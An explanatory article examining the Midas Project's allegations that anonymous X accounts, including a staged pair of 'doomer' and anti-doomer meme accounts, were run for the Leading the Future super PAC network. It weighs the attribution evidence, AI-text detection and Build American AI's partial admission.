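# The Midas Project's allegations about anonymous X accounts and the Leading the Future super PAC

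## The October 2026 video and the groups it names

On 14 October 2026, twenty days before the US midterm elections, Tyler Johnston released a 21-minute video titled *The Fake Accounts Fueling OpenAI's Political Machine*. Johnston heads the Midas Project, a nonprofit that watches AI companies. The video revisits his investigations of several anonymous X accounts that attacked critics of the AI industry or posed as such critics, and he alleges that the accounts are connected to the political network around Leading the Future. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must report its donors and may not give money to candidates. It is at the centre of the largest AI super PAC network, and five donors from the technology industry have supplied nearly all of its money.

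The video mostly retells findings that Johnston had already published. In April 2026 he wrote about an account called Doomer Daylight and a news site largely written by software. In June he and Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics, wrote about two accounts, "Doomers are dumb" and "Jonathan Doomer". The October video presents these cases as one story and names OpenAI in its title. No new document or admission is known to have come out with the video, so the case rests on the written pieces.

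The title claims more than the allegation does. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna are large donors to Leading the Future. OpenAI says they gave in a personal capacity and that the company has given nothing. If Johnston is right about every account, he has tied them to the super PAC, its sister groups or their contractors, but the super PAC's link to OpenAI is still disputed.

Neither Leading the Future nor OpenAI appears to have responded publicly to the video. Two weeks after its release, The Intercept asked the super PAC for comment on an analysis of its spending and got no response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of that analysis. It is just as hard to find any consequences of the video. The New York Times reported, and Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* repeats, that Brockman backed out of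 giving the network another $25 million, but he did so in September, before the video came out.

Johnston then turned to a separate matter. On 10 November, in Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, he traced a set of pro-Nvidia accounts to an Israeli influence operation. Six days later, Philip Dowdell reported in the same publication's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* that more than 80 influencers had probably taken money to push largely pro-industry articles. Dowdell's article names Leading the Future's sister group, Build American AI, because one of the posts was disclosed as an advertisement and mentioned the group.

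### Johnston and the Midas Project

Johnston is executive director of the Midas Project, which Tom's Hardware describes as an AI safety nonprofit in *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*. The group publishes its investigations in Model Republic. They rely on publicly visible material, including the code a website sends to a reader's browser, the client list on a public relations firm's website, and the route a shortened link takes to its destination. For his April article on the news site, *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston ran all 94 of the site's stories through a detector of AI-written text and read the site's public code and story database.

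Outsiders can repeat most of this work, which is a strength. But Johnston has no power to demand bank records or private messages, which would probably hold the answers to the hardest questions. He is also a party to the dispute. In the same article, he writes that the political machine he describes had begun targeting him personally through an anonymous account. That doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to examine each inference closely and to look at who funds the Midas Project.

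### Leading the Future and its sister groups

Two consultants, one Republican and one Democratic, lead the super PAC. Zac Moffatt co-founded Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, and has since taken a senior post at its parent company, Stagwell. Josh Vlasto used to work for two New York Democrats, Andrew Cuomo and Chuck Schumer, and is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC network. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*, a profile of the Leading the Future network from its first months, describes both men's careers.

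The Fairshake connection matters because Fairshake supplied the model. Sledge (2026) writes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept, that the crypto industry built up a huge political fund, used it to punish candidates who opposed the regulation it wanted, and gave to allies and potential allies in both parties.

Leading the Future has two affiliated committees, Think Big, which deals with Democrats, and American Mission, which deals with Republicans. For the investigative outlet Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Koltai compares Think Big's promotion of the Democrat Ben McAdams in Utah as a man who "fought back against MAGA" with a Texas ad that praised the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". This may seem cynical, but it is different from running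 a fake account. Google's public archive of political ads lists Think Big as the advertiser, so a voter in Utah could find out who was behind its ads.

The allegations about the June pair of accounts lead to Build American AI, which is less transparent. It is a 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit that may do political advocacy and need not publish its donors; critics call such funding "dark money". Leading the Future funds it and Nathan Leamer directs it. Lorenz and Johnston's *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets* reports that it incorporated in Nevada in the summer of 2025 and began campaigning publicly around October of that year. Much of its work is ordinary issue advertising. Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* counts at least $2.5 million in television ads ordered in Ohio, $1.5 million in Wisconsin and $1.1 million in Kansas between 7 September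 and 24 October 2026. The Ohio ads credited data centres with bringing jobs to the state and endorsed neither Senate candidate. The group's head of communications, Jesse Hunt, confirmed a total of more than $5 million for the three states.

Targeted Victory is connected to these groups mostly through its former staff. Leamer was its vice president of public affairs. Jill Barclay, whom company filings name as Build American AI's president, was a managing director there. A third former executive, Josh Arnold, now lobbies on AI for Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that is the super PAC's largest backer. Johnston also says that Leading the Future's websites share many legal and technical features with those of other Targeted Victory clients.

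This is good evidence that the leading people know one another and use the same suppliers, but weak evidence about who wrote a given post on X, because political consulting is a small field where people often change employers. Transformer also cites a 2022 Washington Post report that Meta had hired Targeted Victory, allegedly to turn the public against TikTok. If that is right, the firm has campaigned against a client's rival before, but it doesn't follow that it took on this campaign.

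### The money

Leading the Future had raised about $125.79 million for the 2026 election cycle by 29 October, according to the federal filings that Truthdig cites. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and their firm gave another $50 million. Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each. Those five donors gave $125 million of the total.

About four-fifths of Leading the Future's money came from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and its founders, and one-fifth from the Brockmans. Johnston nonetheless calls the group "OpenAI's super PAC", a phrase headline writers have picked up. In April he wrote that the funding came primarily from Brockman "alongside OpenAI investor a16z", naming the smaller donor first. The firm is tied to OpenAI through its stake in the company, but it also has stakes in many other AI companies and its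 own reasons to dislike regulation.

Leading the Future has a rival network, Public First, which says it supports tighter regulation and whose donors include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Most of the election spending came early, and Sledge found that the two networks together spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had written a state bill to regulate AI, was running for Congress and lost in June.

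The AI super PACs then pulled back, putting only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races. Sledge's interviewees attributed this to public anger about data centres and jobs. Bot Mutiny puts Leading the Future's own spending on general election races at $7.4 million by 26 October, with $34 million in cash left across the network. Most of the competitive candidates it had backed lost in November, including Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, whom American Mission had supported with more than $2 million.

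By a rough calculation, more than $30 million of the $125.79 million remains after subtracting the cash on hand, the general election spending, and the entire $50.7 million from the primaries, even though part of that $50.7 million was Public First's money. The remainder presumably went to the nonprofit, staff and consultants, and advertising that names no candidate, but the totals don't break down the shares. A few thousand dollars a month for someone to run an anonymous X account would be hard to notice in any of those categories.

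The itemised filings ought to help, since a super PAC has to list the recipients of its payments as well as its donors. But The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that the practice violates federal disclosure rules. This may not be the same $30 million as the remainder above. When the payee on the form is a new company with no history, a reader cannot tell which firm did the work.

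### Sockpuppets, astroturf and false flags

Three terms recur in the dispute, and critics of the network sometimes use them as if they were interchangeable.

A sockpuppet account uses a false identity to hide who is speaking. In a talk on the OpenAI forum, Ben Nimmo, who works on influence operations at OpenAI, described the classic case as a couple of hundred Russians in a room in St Petersburg running social media accounts while pretending to be Americans. Nimmo said most of their posts were plain opinions about which candidate was better, and were neither false nor hateful. The danger lay in the false identity and in the appearance of consensus that many such accounts create. By that standard, what a meme account posts matters less than whether it misleads readers about its source.

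Anonymity alone does not make an account a sockpuppet. The newsletter Obsolete mentions Roon, an OpenAI employee who posts under a pseudonym. Few would call that account a sockpuppet, because readers know where Roon works and can take that into account.

Astroturfing means making paid advocacy look like independent public opinion. If a landlords' association sets up a group called Tenants Against Rent Control and pays for its letters to the newspaper, that is astroturfing, even if every signature is real. Johnston applies the word to Build American AI's claim of nearly a million "grassroots" supporters, because the group built the list through extensive paid advertising. This looks like a borderline case, since the people who responded to the ads may well have meant what they signed.

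A false-flag account is a sockpuppet that poses as a member of the opposing side to discredit that side. For example, a factory owner might join the strikers' online group under an invented name and propose burning the factory down. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, used the term in the headline of *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* in June 2026, days after Lorenz and Johnston published.

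This is the most serious of the three charges and the hardest to prove, because a sincere "doomer" (a mostly derogatory word for someone who thinks advanced AI may cause catastrophe) could write the same threatening sentence as a paid impostor. Showing which side the author is really on takes evidence from outside the account.

### Three questions of attribution

Attributing an account means establishing who operates it (writes and publishes its posts), who pays the operator, and who gave the instructions or at least knew about the posts and approved them. Much of the confusion in this affair comes from answering one of these questions and presenting the result as the answer to another.

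The answers can easily differ. Suppose a super PAC funds a nonprofit, the nonprofit hires a consulting firm for "digital services", and the firm passes part of the job to a freelancer, who invents an angry character and starts posting. The freelancer is the operator, and the donors' money has paid for the work after changing hands four times. That doesn't establish whether anyone above the freelancer asked for the character or even knew about it. Or suppose an employee of the nonprofit runs a meme page at night for fun. The operator then has a direct tie to the network, but nobody has paid for the page or ordered it.

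Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. Login records, a recovery phone number or an operator's confession would show who runs an account. Invoices and contracts would show who pays. Evidence of direction would be messages in which somebody asked for the posts, or saw them and let them continue. Public filings help only with the question of who pays. They show the Brockmans' money reaching Leading the Future, but they don't trace payments once a nonprofit or a private firm starts hiring subcontractors.

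The Tech Oversight Project reported that the accounts' content spread almost exclusively through people close to Leading the Future, including Vlasto. If so, Vlasto had seen some of it and liked it enough to share it, which is awkward for him. But people often share posts by strangers, so his sharing doesn't answer any of the three questions.

The Wire by Acutus, the news site from April, best illustrates how much outside evidence can establish. Johnston found that the president of a small public relations firm, Novus Public Affairs, had twice promoted the site's articles on X, that the site's coverage overlapped with the firm's client work, and that the firm listed Targeted Victory as a client. He inferred from this that Leading the Future might be using the site. Landymore, in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, judged the links to OpenAI "circumstantial"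 and "not a smoking gun", which was fair at the time.

Leading the Future then issued a statement, which Obsolete reproduces, saying that a third-party vendor appeared to have used the platform without the super PAC's knowledge and that the vendor's engagement was over. Johnston's inference about a connection was sound, since a contractor working for Leading the Future had apparently used the site. The super PAC denied directing that use. The denial may be true, but an organisation that hires through intermediaries would be expected to say the same thing whether or not it knew, and outsiders can't tell which is the case without the vendor's emails.

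## Doomer Daylight, the first account

In early April 2026, Johnston published the first of his cases, about an anonymous X account called Doomer Daylight. He summarised it later that month in his article about the AI-written news site. According to Johnston, the account attacked OpenAI's critics, including him, with AI-generated posts meant "to manufacture the appearance of grassroots opposition". He attributes the account to the political operation around Leading the Future.

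Doomer Daylight openly sided with the industry, so nobody accuses it of being a false flag. The allegation is that a paid operator posed as an ordinary member of the public. In his summary, Johnston gives no start date or follower count and names no target besides himself, so the account's reach is unclear. Reach matters because an account with 200 followers can annoy the people it attacks but can hardly pass for a popular movement.

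Johnston's case, by his own summary, rests on what the account argued, how its posts were written and a resemblance between certain websites. The arguments are the weakest part. The talking points he associates with Leading the Future are disparaging Anthropic, criticising the states that regulate AI (Democratic and Republican alike), and blaming journalists and grassroots organisers for recent violence against OpenAI. He writes that operatives linked to the super PAC push similar arguments, and he lists Doomer Daylight among those operatives, alongside Moffatt, Vlasto, Leamer and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. That assumes the link he has to show. Anyone who follows Leamer on X could pick up his arguments, and many people dislike AI regulation without being paid to.

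The reasoning in the two April cases is also somewhat circular. Johnston cites shared talking points to tie the news site to the network, and Doomer Daylight is one of his examples of an account that uses them. If the account turned out to be run by a hobbyist, Johnston would have to drop that example, though he has other evidence about the site.

### What shared website features can show

The technical evidence is that Leading the Future's websites resemble those of other Targeted Victory clients. Johnston doesn't list the shared features in his summary, and the strength of this evidence depends heavily on which ones they are.

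Most political websites carry a privacy policy and terms of use, and a group that sends text messages also needs a paragraph in which subscribers consent to receive them. Few people write these from scratch. A consulting firm will typically have a lawyer draft one set, which its staff then paste into each new client's site with the name changed. If two sites share unusual wording, this therefore suggests that the same people built both, and a shared mistake, such as a different client's name left in by accident, suggests it more strongly. But anybody can copy published text, and free online generators produce the same paragraphs for thousands of unrelated sites. The law also dictates some of the wording. A super PAC's website has to state who paid for it and that no candidate authorised it, so two unrelated super PACs will have almost the same footer.

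Shared code can similarly suggest that two sites have the same developer, because developers reuse their own work. The code both sites send to visitors' browsers may contain stylesheets, file names or comments that appear nowhere else on the web. A popular commercial template doesn't suggest a common developer, because many thousands of people have bought it. Even rare code may lead only to a freelancer who works for several consultancies at once.

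Anyone can easily check where a website is hosted, but it is easy to read too much into the result. Each domain name leads to the numerical address of a machine that answers requests for the site. Two sites can share an address and have nothing else in common, because cheap hosting companies put hundreds of sites on one address and large intermediaries such as Cloudflare handle requests for millions. A security certificate that covers several domain names is better evidence of a connection, since the issuer checks that the applicant controls each one. However, the applicant is often an agency or a hosting company, which may control the domains on behalf of unrelated clients.

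Tracking identifiers are usually the strongest of these traces. A site that measures its visitors or advertising includes a short code that sends the data to a particular account. Site owners have little reason to send visitor data to a stranger, so a shared code normally means that one party can see the traffic of both sites. It can also have an innocent explanation, since a developer may clone an old site and forget to replace the code, or an agency may run all its clients through a single account. Google's older analytics codes also contained an account number shared by all the sites in the account, but its current ones don't. A site built in 2025, as Leading the Future's presumably was, would normally have only the newer kind, so this method now reveals fewer connections than it used to.

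Each of these traces can lead to whoever built or maintains a website, but the likely builder here was never much of a secret. When the super PAC launched in August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Moffatt was one of its two leaders and also the chief executive of Targeted Victory. One would expect him to use his own firm, so the resemblance Johnston found between the sites and the firm's other work is not very surprising.

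The usual defence of a vendor, that it serves many clients and isn't responsible for what they do, is a little weaker for Targeted Victory because the firm created at least one of the organisations that pay it. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* describes American Resolve, a nonprofit that Targeted Victory established and that appears to be a channel for funding the firm. The article also covers the Digital First Project, which Leamer ran before he took over Build American AI. So when two sites of "Targeted Victory clients" look alike, the firm may in some cases be more than a hired vendor. That doesn't help link the firm or its nonprofits to an anonymous X account.

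### From the websites to the account

An X account has no hosting, legal pages or tracking codes of its own to compare, because X supplies them. An outsider comparing websites can connect them to the account only through something outside X, such as a website named in its profile, an email address or a link that passes through somebody's tracking system.

Johnston's summary mentions no website belonging to Doomer Daylight. If the account had a site that shared rare code or a tracking identifier with the network's sites, that would be substantial evidence of who operates it. Without such a site, the website comparison only connects Leading the Future to Targeted Victory, a link that was already public, and the evidence tying the account to either of them is its opinions and its prose.

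Other investigations of disguised political groups have found firmer links. Real Change PAC presented itself as progressive while spending millions to attack Democrats from the left. Popular Information's *Email exposes GOP dirty tricks operation* reports that the journalist Andrew Solender noticed that anyone who joined the group's mailing list got a confirmation email from an address at Cavalry LLC, a Republican communications firm. A common template can't easily explain that, because somebody had set up the mailing list to send from the firm's domain, which normally takes access to the firm's systems.

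The email pointed to an operator but didn't show who was paying. That information came later from election filings, which X accounts don't submit. Popular Information's *The money behind a network of sham “progressive” super PACs* reports that Real Change PAC and two similar committees got all their money from another super PAC. That super PAC had received all its funding for the cycle, more than $30 million, from the American Prosperity Alliance, a Republican dark money group.

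The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, tied a news site called the Morning Mirror to Forward Majority, a liberal dark money group. The centre had no single revealing email and instead combined several kinds of evidence, the Columbia Journalism Review reported: Meta's public archive of advertisements, the site's articles and metadata, memos on the super PAC's website, and pages that an advertising agency had left open on its client portal. The researchers found that the Morning Mirror's paid ads overlapped with the small set of legislative districts that Forward Majority was targeting. They also found a batch of image files used to make the ads.

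The Morning Mirror case is stronger than even a long list of common website features, because a shared web template would not explain why a news site advertises in the same few districts as a political group. Ten features that all come from one agency's template count as one piece of evidence, since the same decision produced them all. Johnston's "many" characteristics may also come from a single template.

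In Johnston's later Model Republic investigation of pro-Nvidia accounts, by contrast, the evidence comes from the accounts themselves. Six accounts defended Nvidia's chief executive in nearly the same words after a damaging news report, and one account posted an identical reply three times in eight minutes. X listed about 80 percent of the more than 400 accounts as American but warned, for nearly all of those, that the location might be wrong. Johnston linked to archived copies of many of the posts, so readers can check them even if the accounts disappear.

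Much of this depends on having many accounts to compare. With only one account, there is no copied wording to find, and the account could easily belong to one person. In the Nvidia case, good evidence that the accounts were fake did not reveal the client. Nvidia said it was trying to identify the source of the posts but had not yet done so.

### Whether the posts were written by AI

Johnston describes Doomer Daylight's posts as AI-generated, but he doesn't explain in his summary how he reached that view. For the news site, he used Pangram, a commercial detector that, he writes, "credibly claims a near-zero false-positive rate", meaning that it claims to almost never label human writing as AI-written. If he used Pangram on the posts too, the result would need more caution than it does for full-length articles.

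Detectors of this sort are statistical classifiers, trained on large numbers of human and AI texts to recognize differences in word choice, rhythm and structure. Each word is weak evidence, so the classifier has to combine many of them. If each word contributed a small, independent piece of evidence, the signal would grow in proportion to the number of words, while the random noise would grow with the square root. An 800-word article is twenty times as long as a 40-word post, so the classifier could separate human from AI writing about four and a half times as clearly. Real words aren't independent, so the exact figure isn't reliable, but longer texts are still easier to classify. A standard X post is limited to 280 characters, or about 45 words, although paying users can write more.

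A small increase in a detector's false-positive rate can make many more of its flags wrong. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 short political posts, of which AI wrote 200, a detector that catches 80 percent of the AI posts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the human ones will flag 160 AI posts and 40 human ones, so one flagged post in five is a mistake. If it wrongly flags only one human post in a thousand, nearly every flag is correct. This is why a false-positive rate measured on long documents can't simply be applied to tweets.

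Testing a whole account helps because chance alone is unlikely to explain a detector flagging nearly every one of several hundred posts. But the errors may have a common cause. A detector might flag every post by someone who writes in polished slogans or has a chatbot fix the grammar of each draft. Combining many posts gives the detector a longer text to work on, but that text is unlike the essays and articles on which such tools tend to do best.

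Even if Johnston is right that a chatbot wrote all of it, that would tell us how the operator works but almost nothing about who the operator is. At an event on the OpenAI forum, a speaker compared an ordinary user who asks a chatbot for a political post with somebody tied to Chinese law enforcement who asks for nearly the same thing and publishes it from a fake account. If the company that runs the model can't tell these users apart from their requests, a reader who sees only the finished post has even less evidence.

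AI authorship may even slightly weaken the allegation. Steadily attacking half a dozen critics used to take a lot of time, so it was natural to ask who was paying for it. With a chatbot, a hobbyist can do the same in a few minutes a day.

### Replies and later admissions

Neither Leading the Future nor Targeted Victory appears to have publicly answered the allegation about Doomer Daylight, and nobody is known to have claimed to run the account. There are no known reports that X suspended it, but its current status is unclear.

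The super PAC's statement that a third-party vendor had acted without its knowledge referred to a "platform", meaning the AI-written news site, not Doomer Daylight. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, which reproduces the statement, describes several of the network's alleged tricks but doesn't mention Doomer Daylight. No known statement from Build American AI mentions the account either.

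Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* quotes the super PAC's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, who said that Moffatt and Vlasto alone make all decisions about candidates, policy and operations. Hunt was rebutting the idea that OpenAI has a say. If his statement is true, and the account were ever shown to be part of the super PAC's operation, the two men would be responsible for it. Nobody has shown that Targeted Victory ran the account. If it did, Moffatt would find it harder to say he didn't know, because he was running the firm when the super PAC launched. He still might not have known, since chief executives don't follow every small job.

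The super PAC's statement about the news site makes Johnston's suspicion more plausible than it was in early April, because it suggests that at least one vendor working for the network was willing to use a disguised outlet. That would justify asking Leading the Future's vendors whether any of them ran Doomer Daylight. Until one of them answers, or evidence turns up from the account itself, the connection between Doomer Daylight and the super PAC remains Johnston's inference.

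## "Doomers are dumb" and "Jonathan Doomer", the pair exposed in June 2026

On 3 June 2026, Lorenz and Johnston published an investigation of two X accounts that had been arguing with each other about AI since the previous autumn. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about the technology, and "Jonathan Doomer" posed as one of them. The evidence was circumstantial, as it had been for Doomer Daylight, but this time Build American AI confirmed part of the findings, admitting by 5 June that an outside vendor ran the accounts.

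### Two characters

"Doomers are dumb" appeared on X in July 2025, ten days after Build American AI filed its articles of incorporation in Nevada. At first it looked like an ordinary meme page made to go viral. Its early posts were generic jokes, including one about a cheating "waifu", a cartoon character whom a fan treats as a wife. In October, around the time Build American AI began to campaign in public, the page switched to posting relentlessly about AI.

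It also began arguing with Jonathan Doomer, supposedly an AI sceptic who had quit his job to spread warnings on Twitter. According to Lorenz and Johnston, that account started posting about AI on the same day.

Obsolete, which calls the character "John Doomer", quotes several of the examples they collected. The account called supporters of AI "assimilated" and compared Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to a caterpillar, found in Hawaii, that kills insects and wears their body parts as armour. It predicted an AI apocalypse in less than 12 months. It also boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies' headquarters to sabotage the air conditioning in their data centres, although most data centres are elsewhere.

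In one post, the account replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the phrase "we don't call 911". Many Americans would know the phrase from joke signs that gun owners hang outside their homes, which imply that the owner would sooner shoot an intruder than wait for the police. The attack on Altman's home came two weeks later. Nobody has shown that the attacker saw the post, and there is no reason to assume it. The date matters because people associated with the super PAC later blamed inflammatory language of this kind for the violence.

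Nathan Leamer, Build American AI's director, made a similar argument in April 2026, after somebody shot at the door of a local councilman named Gibson. Leamer wrote in the Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, that public hearings were the proper place to argue about data centres. He told those "fostering public panic" to decide whether they were leading a revolution or a performance, and said that a performance had to end. The Jonathan Doomer account had by then been posting for about six months. Leamer may not have known about it, but if he did, he was condemning other people for something his own side was helping to produce.

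The posts aimed at the industry's critics were cruel rather than threatening. The Tech Oversight Project describes memes that used pictures of people with Down syndrome to ridicule these critics, along with personal attacks on lawmakers and advocates. It doesn't specify which account posted which meme, though "Doomers are dumb" was the account meant to ridicule critics.

It is unclear how many people saw the posts, because no reliable follower or view counts have come out. The missing counts make it hard to judge the effect of "Doomers are dumb", since a page that nobody reads can't do much to shift opinion. They matter less for "Jonathan Doomer", because a fake extremist can do harm with a smaller audience. One screenshot of the rifle post, passed to a journalist or a congressional aide as an example of what doomers are like, could do more damage than if a thousand ordinary readers saw it.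 No such use of the account seems to have come to light.

### The dates

The ten-day gap in July is the weaker of the two clues about timing. A page opened on a random day of the year would have about a 3 percent chance of falling within ten days after the filing. But an investigator could have found it just as striking if the page had appeared shortly before the filing, or close to the super PAC's launch in August or the start of the group's public campaign in October, so it isn't remarkable that the page appeared close to one of these dates.

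The page's purpose in July is also unclear. Somebody may have planned it as a political account from the start and posted harmless jokes for three months to give it a history and some followers before the campaign began. Operators of fake accounts do this because a new account that talks about a single political subject looks suspicious. Or a company that makes memes may have already had a generic page and used it for a client that arrived in October, in which case the July date is a coincidence.

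The page's name could help decide between these. If it was called "Doomers are dumb" in July, whoever named it already had AI critics in mind, whatever the first jokes were about. But X lets users change an account's handle and display name without changing its join date. If the page took its name only in October, the name would be little evidence of its purpose in July.

The October posts are more interesting because two accounts took up the same subject on the same day. How surprising that is depends on how the investigators came to compare the accounts.

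Suppose that two unrelated accounts each change subject once, on a random day of the same year. The chance that both change on the same day is 1 in 365, or about 0.3 percent. That figure applies only if someone picked out those two accounts before looking at their dates. Someone who compares one account with 100 unrelated ones has a 24 percent chance of finding at least one match by luck. Someone who compares every pair among 50 such accounts makes 1,225 comparisons and has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one match.

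The days aren't equally likely, either, because people tend to start posting about AI when it is in the news. If half of all such changes in subject fell evenly on ten busy news days and the rest were spread evenly over the other 355, about one in 39 pairs of unrelated accounts would change on the same day, instead of one in 365.

How much difference this makes depends on what one believed beforehand. Suppose one in 50 pairs of quarrelling accounts has a single operator, and such an operator would launch both on the same day half the time. A shared date then raises the probability of a single operator from 2 percent to about 79 percent with the 1-in-365 figure, but only to about 28 percent with the 1-in-39 figure. All these inputs are invented, but they show that the same coincidence can be close to convincing or merely suggestive, depending on an easily overlooked assumption about busy news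 days.

The investigators probably didn't need to search through many accounts to find this pair, because the two were already arguing in public. That makes it less likely that their dates matched by chance. But one account could also have prompted the other. A stranger might have seen the page's first jokes about doomers and started replying in character the same afternoon, in which case the dates would match even though different people ran the accounts. The stranger would have had to be very quick, though, since the page had been posting about other things until then.

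The shared date is fairly good evidence that one person or team was behind both accounts, but it doesn't show who, if anyone, was paying. A consultancy might have run them for a client or as a sample to show future clients. One person might also have run both for fun.

### A quarrel with oneself

Anyone who runs both sides of an argument controls what the opponent says. Real AI critics often give long, careful explanations, which are hard to mock on a meme page. Jonathan Doomer could supply a ridiculous claim whenever the page needed one. The exchange also makes both accounts look more independent than they are, because readers don't usually suspect that two people insulting each other are working together.

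The replies also have a practical benefit, since each one can put one account's posts in front of the other's followers. The ranking code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a reply much more weight than a like, but X has changed its ranking since then, so it is unclear how large the effect is today.

None of this proves that the quarrel was staged. Real enemies on X also argue for months and tend to pick the most foolish opponent they can find. Better evidence would be details that a single operator would struggle to disguise. Two accounts run by one person will usually go quiet during the same hours and on the same holidays. They may share odd spellings or use the same image template. One may answer the other faster than a stranger could have read the post. Scheduling software can hide some of this, but most people get careless over several months.

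Even then, the sparring and the shared start date are little more than one clue, since anyone planning to run the two accounts as a pair would naturally start them on the same day and have them talk to each other.

### Who shared the posts

Besides Josh Vlasto, the Tech Oversight Project names Jason Kwon of OpenAI among the people who amplified the accounts' content. It misidentifies Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, as its chief operating officer. The mistake is small, but the group is a campaigning organization that wants the super PAC to look bad, so its claims that are harder to check deserve some caution.

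Both men might well have shared the posts regardless of who made them. The project's broader claim, that people affiliated with the super PAC did almost all the amplifying, would be stronger evidence. Plenty of X users think fears about AI are silly and have no connection to any super PAC, and a funny page on the subject ought to attract some of them. If it had hardly any fans outside one organisation's circle, that would suggest colleagues were passing it around. But the project gives no count, and "almost exclusively" could describe nine shares out of ten or 900 out of 1,000. The project also defines the super PAC's affiliates broadly enough to include Kwon. OpenAI denies any corporate affiliation, so counting its executives as affiliates assumes part of what critics are trying to prove.

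The timing of Vlasto's share would be a better clue. How he found the page would need explaining if he shared it in its first days of posting about AI, when it had few readers, but not if he shared it months later, after others had.

His sharing affects what he can plausibly say now. If only he and Zac Moffatt make the super PAC's decisions, as its spokesman told Transformer, then one of the two people in charge had seen some of the content and passed it on. He may still not have known that a vendor to his sister group was making it. In that case, the network was paying for posts that its own leader mistook for popular support.

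### Memelord's alleged role

The Midas Project alleges that one company, Memelord Technologies, ran both accounts. *Why Did Andrew Cuomo's Campaign Post Content from a Memelord* (2025), an article from the New York news site Hell Gate, describes the company as a paid meme generation service run by the entrepreneur Jason Levin. On 15 August 2025, the X account of Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York posted one of Levin's memes, a smiling cartoon man pointing to a whiteboard. Levin said that somebody had referred him to the campaign the week before, and that he texted the image to a staff member, who liked it.

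Levin's business fits, and so does the timing. Levin was placing memes with a political campaign a few weeks after "Doomers are dumb" appeared and about two months before the account turned to AI. There is also a loose personal connection, because Vlasto once worked for Cuomo. But two people in New York politics can usually be linked this indirectly. Cuomo employed many people in his more than ten years as governor, and Hell Gate doesn't report who made the referral.

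The case has other weaknesses. Any customer of a company that sells a meme generator could use it to fill an X account, so finding the company's templates or style in the posts would point to a user of the product, who may not be the company itself. Levin was also open about having made the Cuomo meme. We wouldn't expect that from a secret operator, although a contract with a confidentiality clause would explain why someone acknowledged that meme but hid their work on the accounts.

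The Cuomo episode also shows how little a supplier's involvement can reveal about payment. Hell Gate asked about Levin's relationship to the campaign and did not report that anyone had paid him. People who sell political content sometimes give it away to win a client. The campaign also posted the meme from its own account, so readers knew whose side it was on even if they didn't know who drew it. Readers of the two doomer accounts didn't know whose side the posts were on or who made them.

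Neither Levin nor Memelord appears to have publicly answered the allegation. The company may have run both accounts, supplied one of them with software or had nothing to do with either. An invoice, a contract or an account recovery address would settle the question, but none is public.

### What Build American AI admitted

In the newsletter Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, dated 5 June, Shakeel Hashim and colleagues reported that Leading the Future's 501(c)(4) had "fessed up" and called the pair "parody meme accounts run by an outside vendor". The statement therefore came on about 4 June, a day after the investigation and three days after OpenAI publicly distanced itself from the super PAC.

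Build American AI's statement referred to accounts in the plural, so the group acknowledged that the two supposed enemies had a common origin. The statement also ruled out the theory that a hobbyist was behind them, and it confirmed the connection to the group that Lorenz and Johnston had inferred from dates and behaviour.

In that sentence, the group defended the content only by calling it "parody". It did not name the vendor there or say who had ordered the accounts, what they cost or who had approved the posts, and it did not play the accounts down as marginal to its work.

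In April, Leading the Future had responded to questions about the AI-written news site by pleading ignorance and announcing that it had dropped a vendor. Build American AI did neither in the words quoted in June. It called the posts parody, which more or less defended them. A group that had just discovered a contractor's fake extremist would more naturally have expressed shock. This suggests that Build American AI knew, at least in general terms, what kind of accounts it had, but that is an inference from a single phrase, which a communications office might have chosen in a hurry.

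Transformer went beyond the admission when it introduced the news by writing that Leading the Future "was also caught operating" the accounts. According to the group, a vendor operated them, and the nonprofit, not the super PAC, answered for the vendor. Later in the year, Obsolete wrote only that Lorenz and Johnston had "connected" Build American AI to the pair, and did not mention the admission.

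Johnston doesn't appear to have published a detailed reply to the statement. He evidently didn't accept "parody" as a sufficient explanation, because he returned to both accounts in the October video.

### Whether anyone has confirmed the payer

When the video revived the story, an October report still said that nobody had confirmed who paid for the accounts. This seems to directly contradict the June statement. The most likely explanation is that the reporter relied on the original investigation, which came out a day or so before the admission. The admission was easy to miss because it came after the story had run and Transformer gave it one line in a long newsletter.

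The October wording can also be defended on a strict reading. Build American AI said that a vendor ran the accounts but did not say, in the words Transformer quotes, that it had paid the vendor to run them. The vendor could conceivably have sold the group something else, such as advertising graphics, and run the two accounts on the side to show what it could do.

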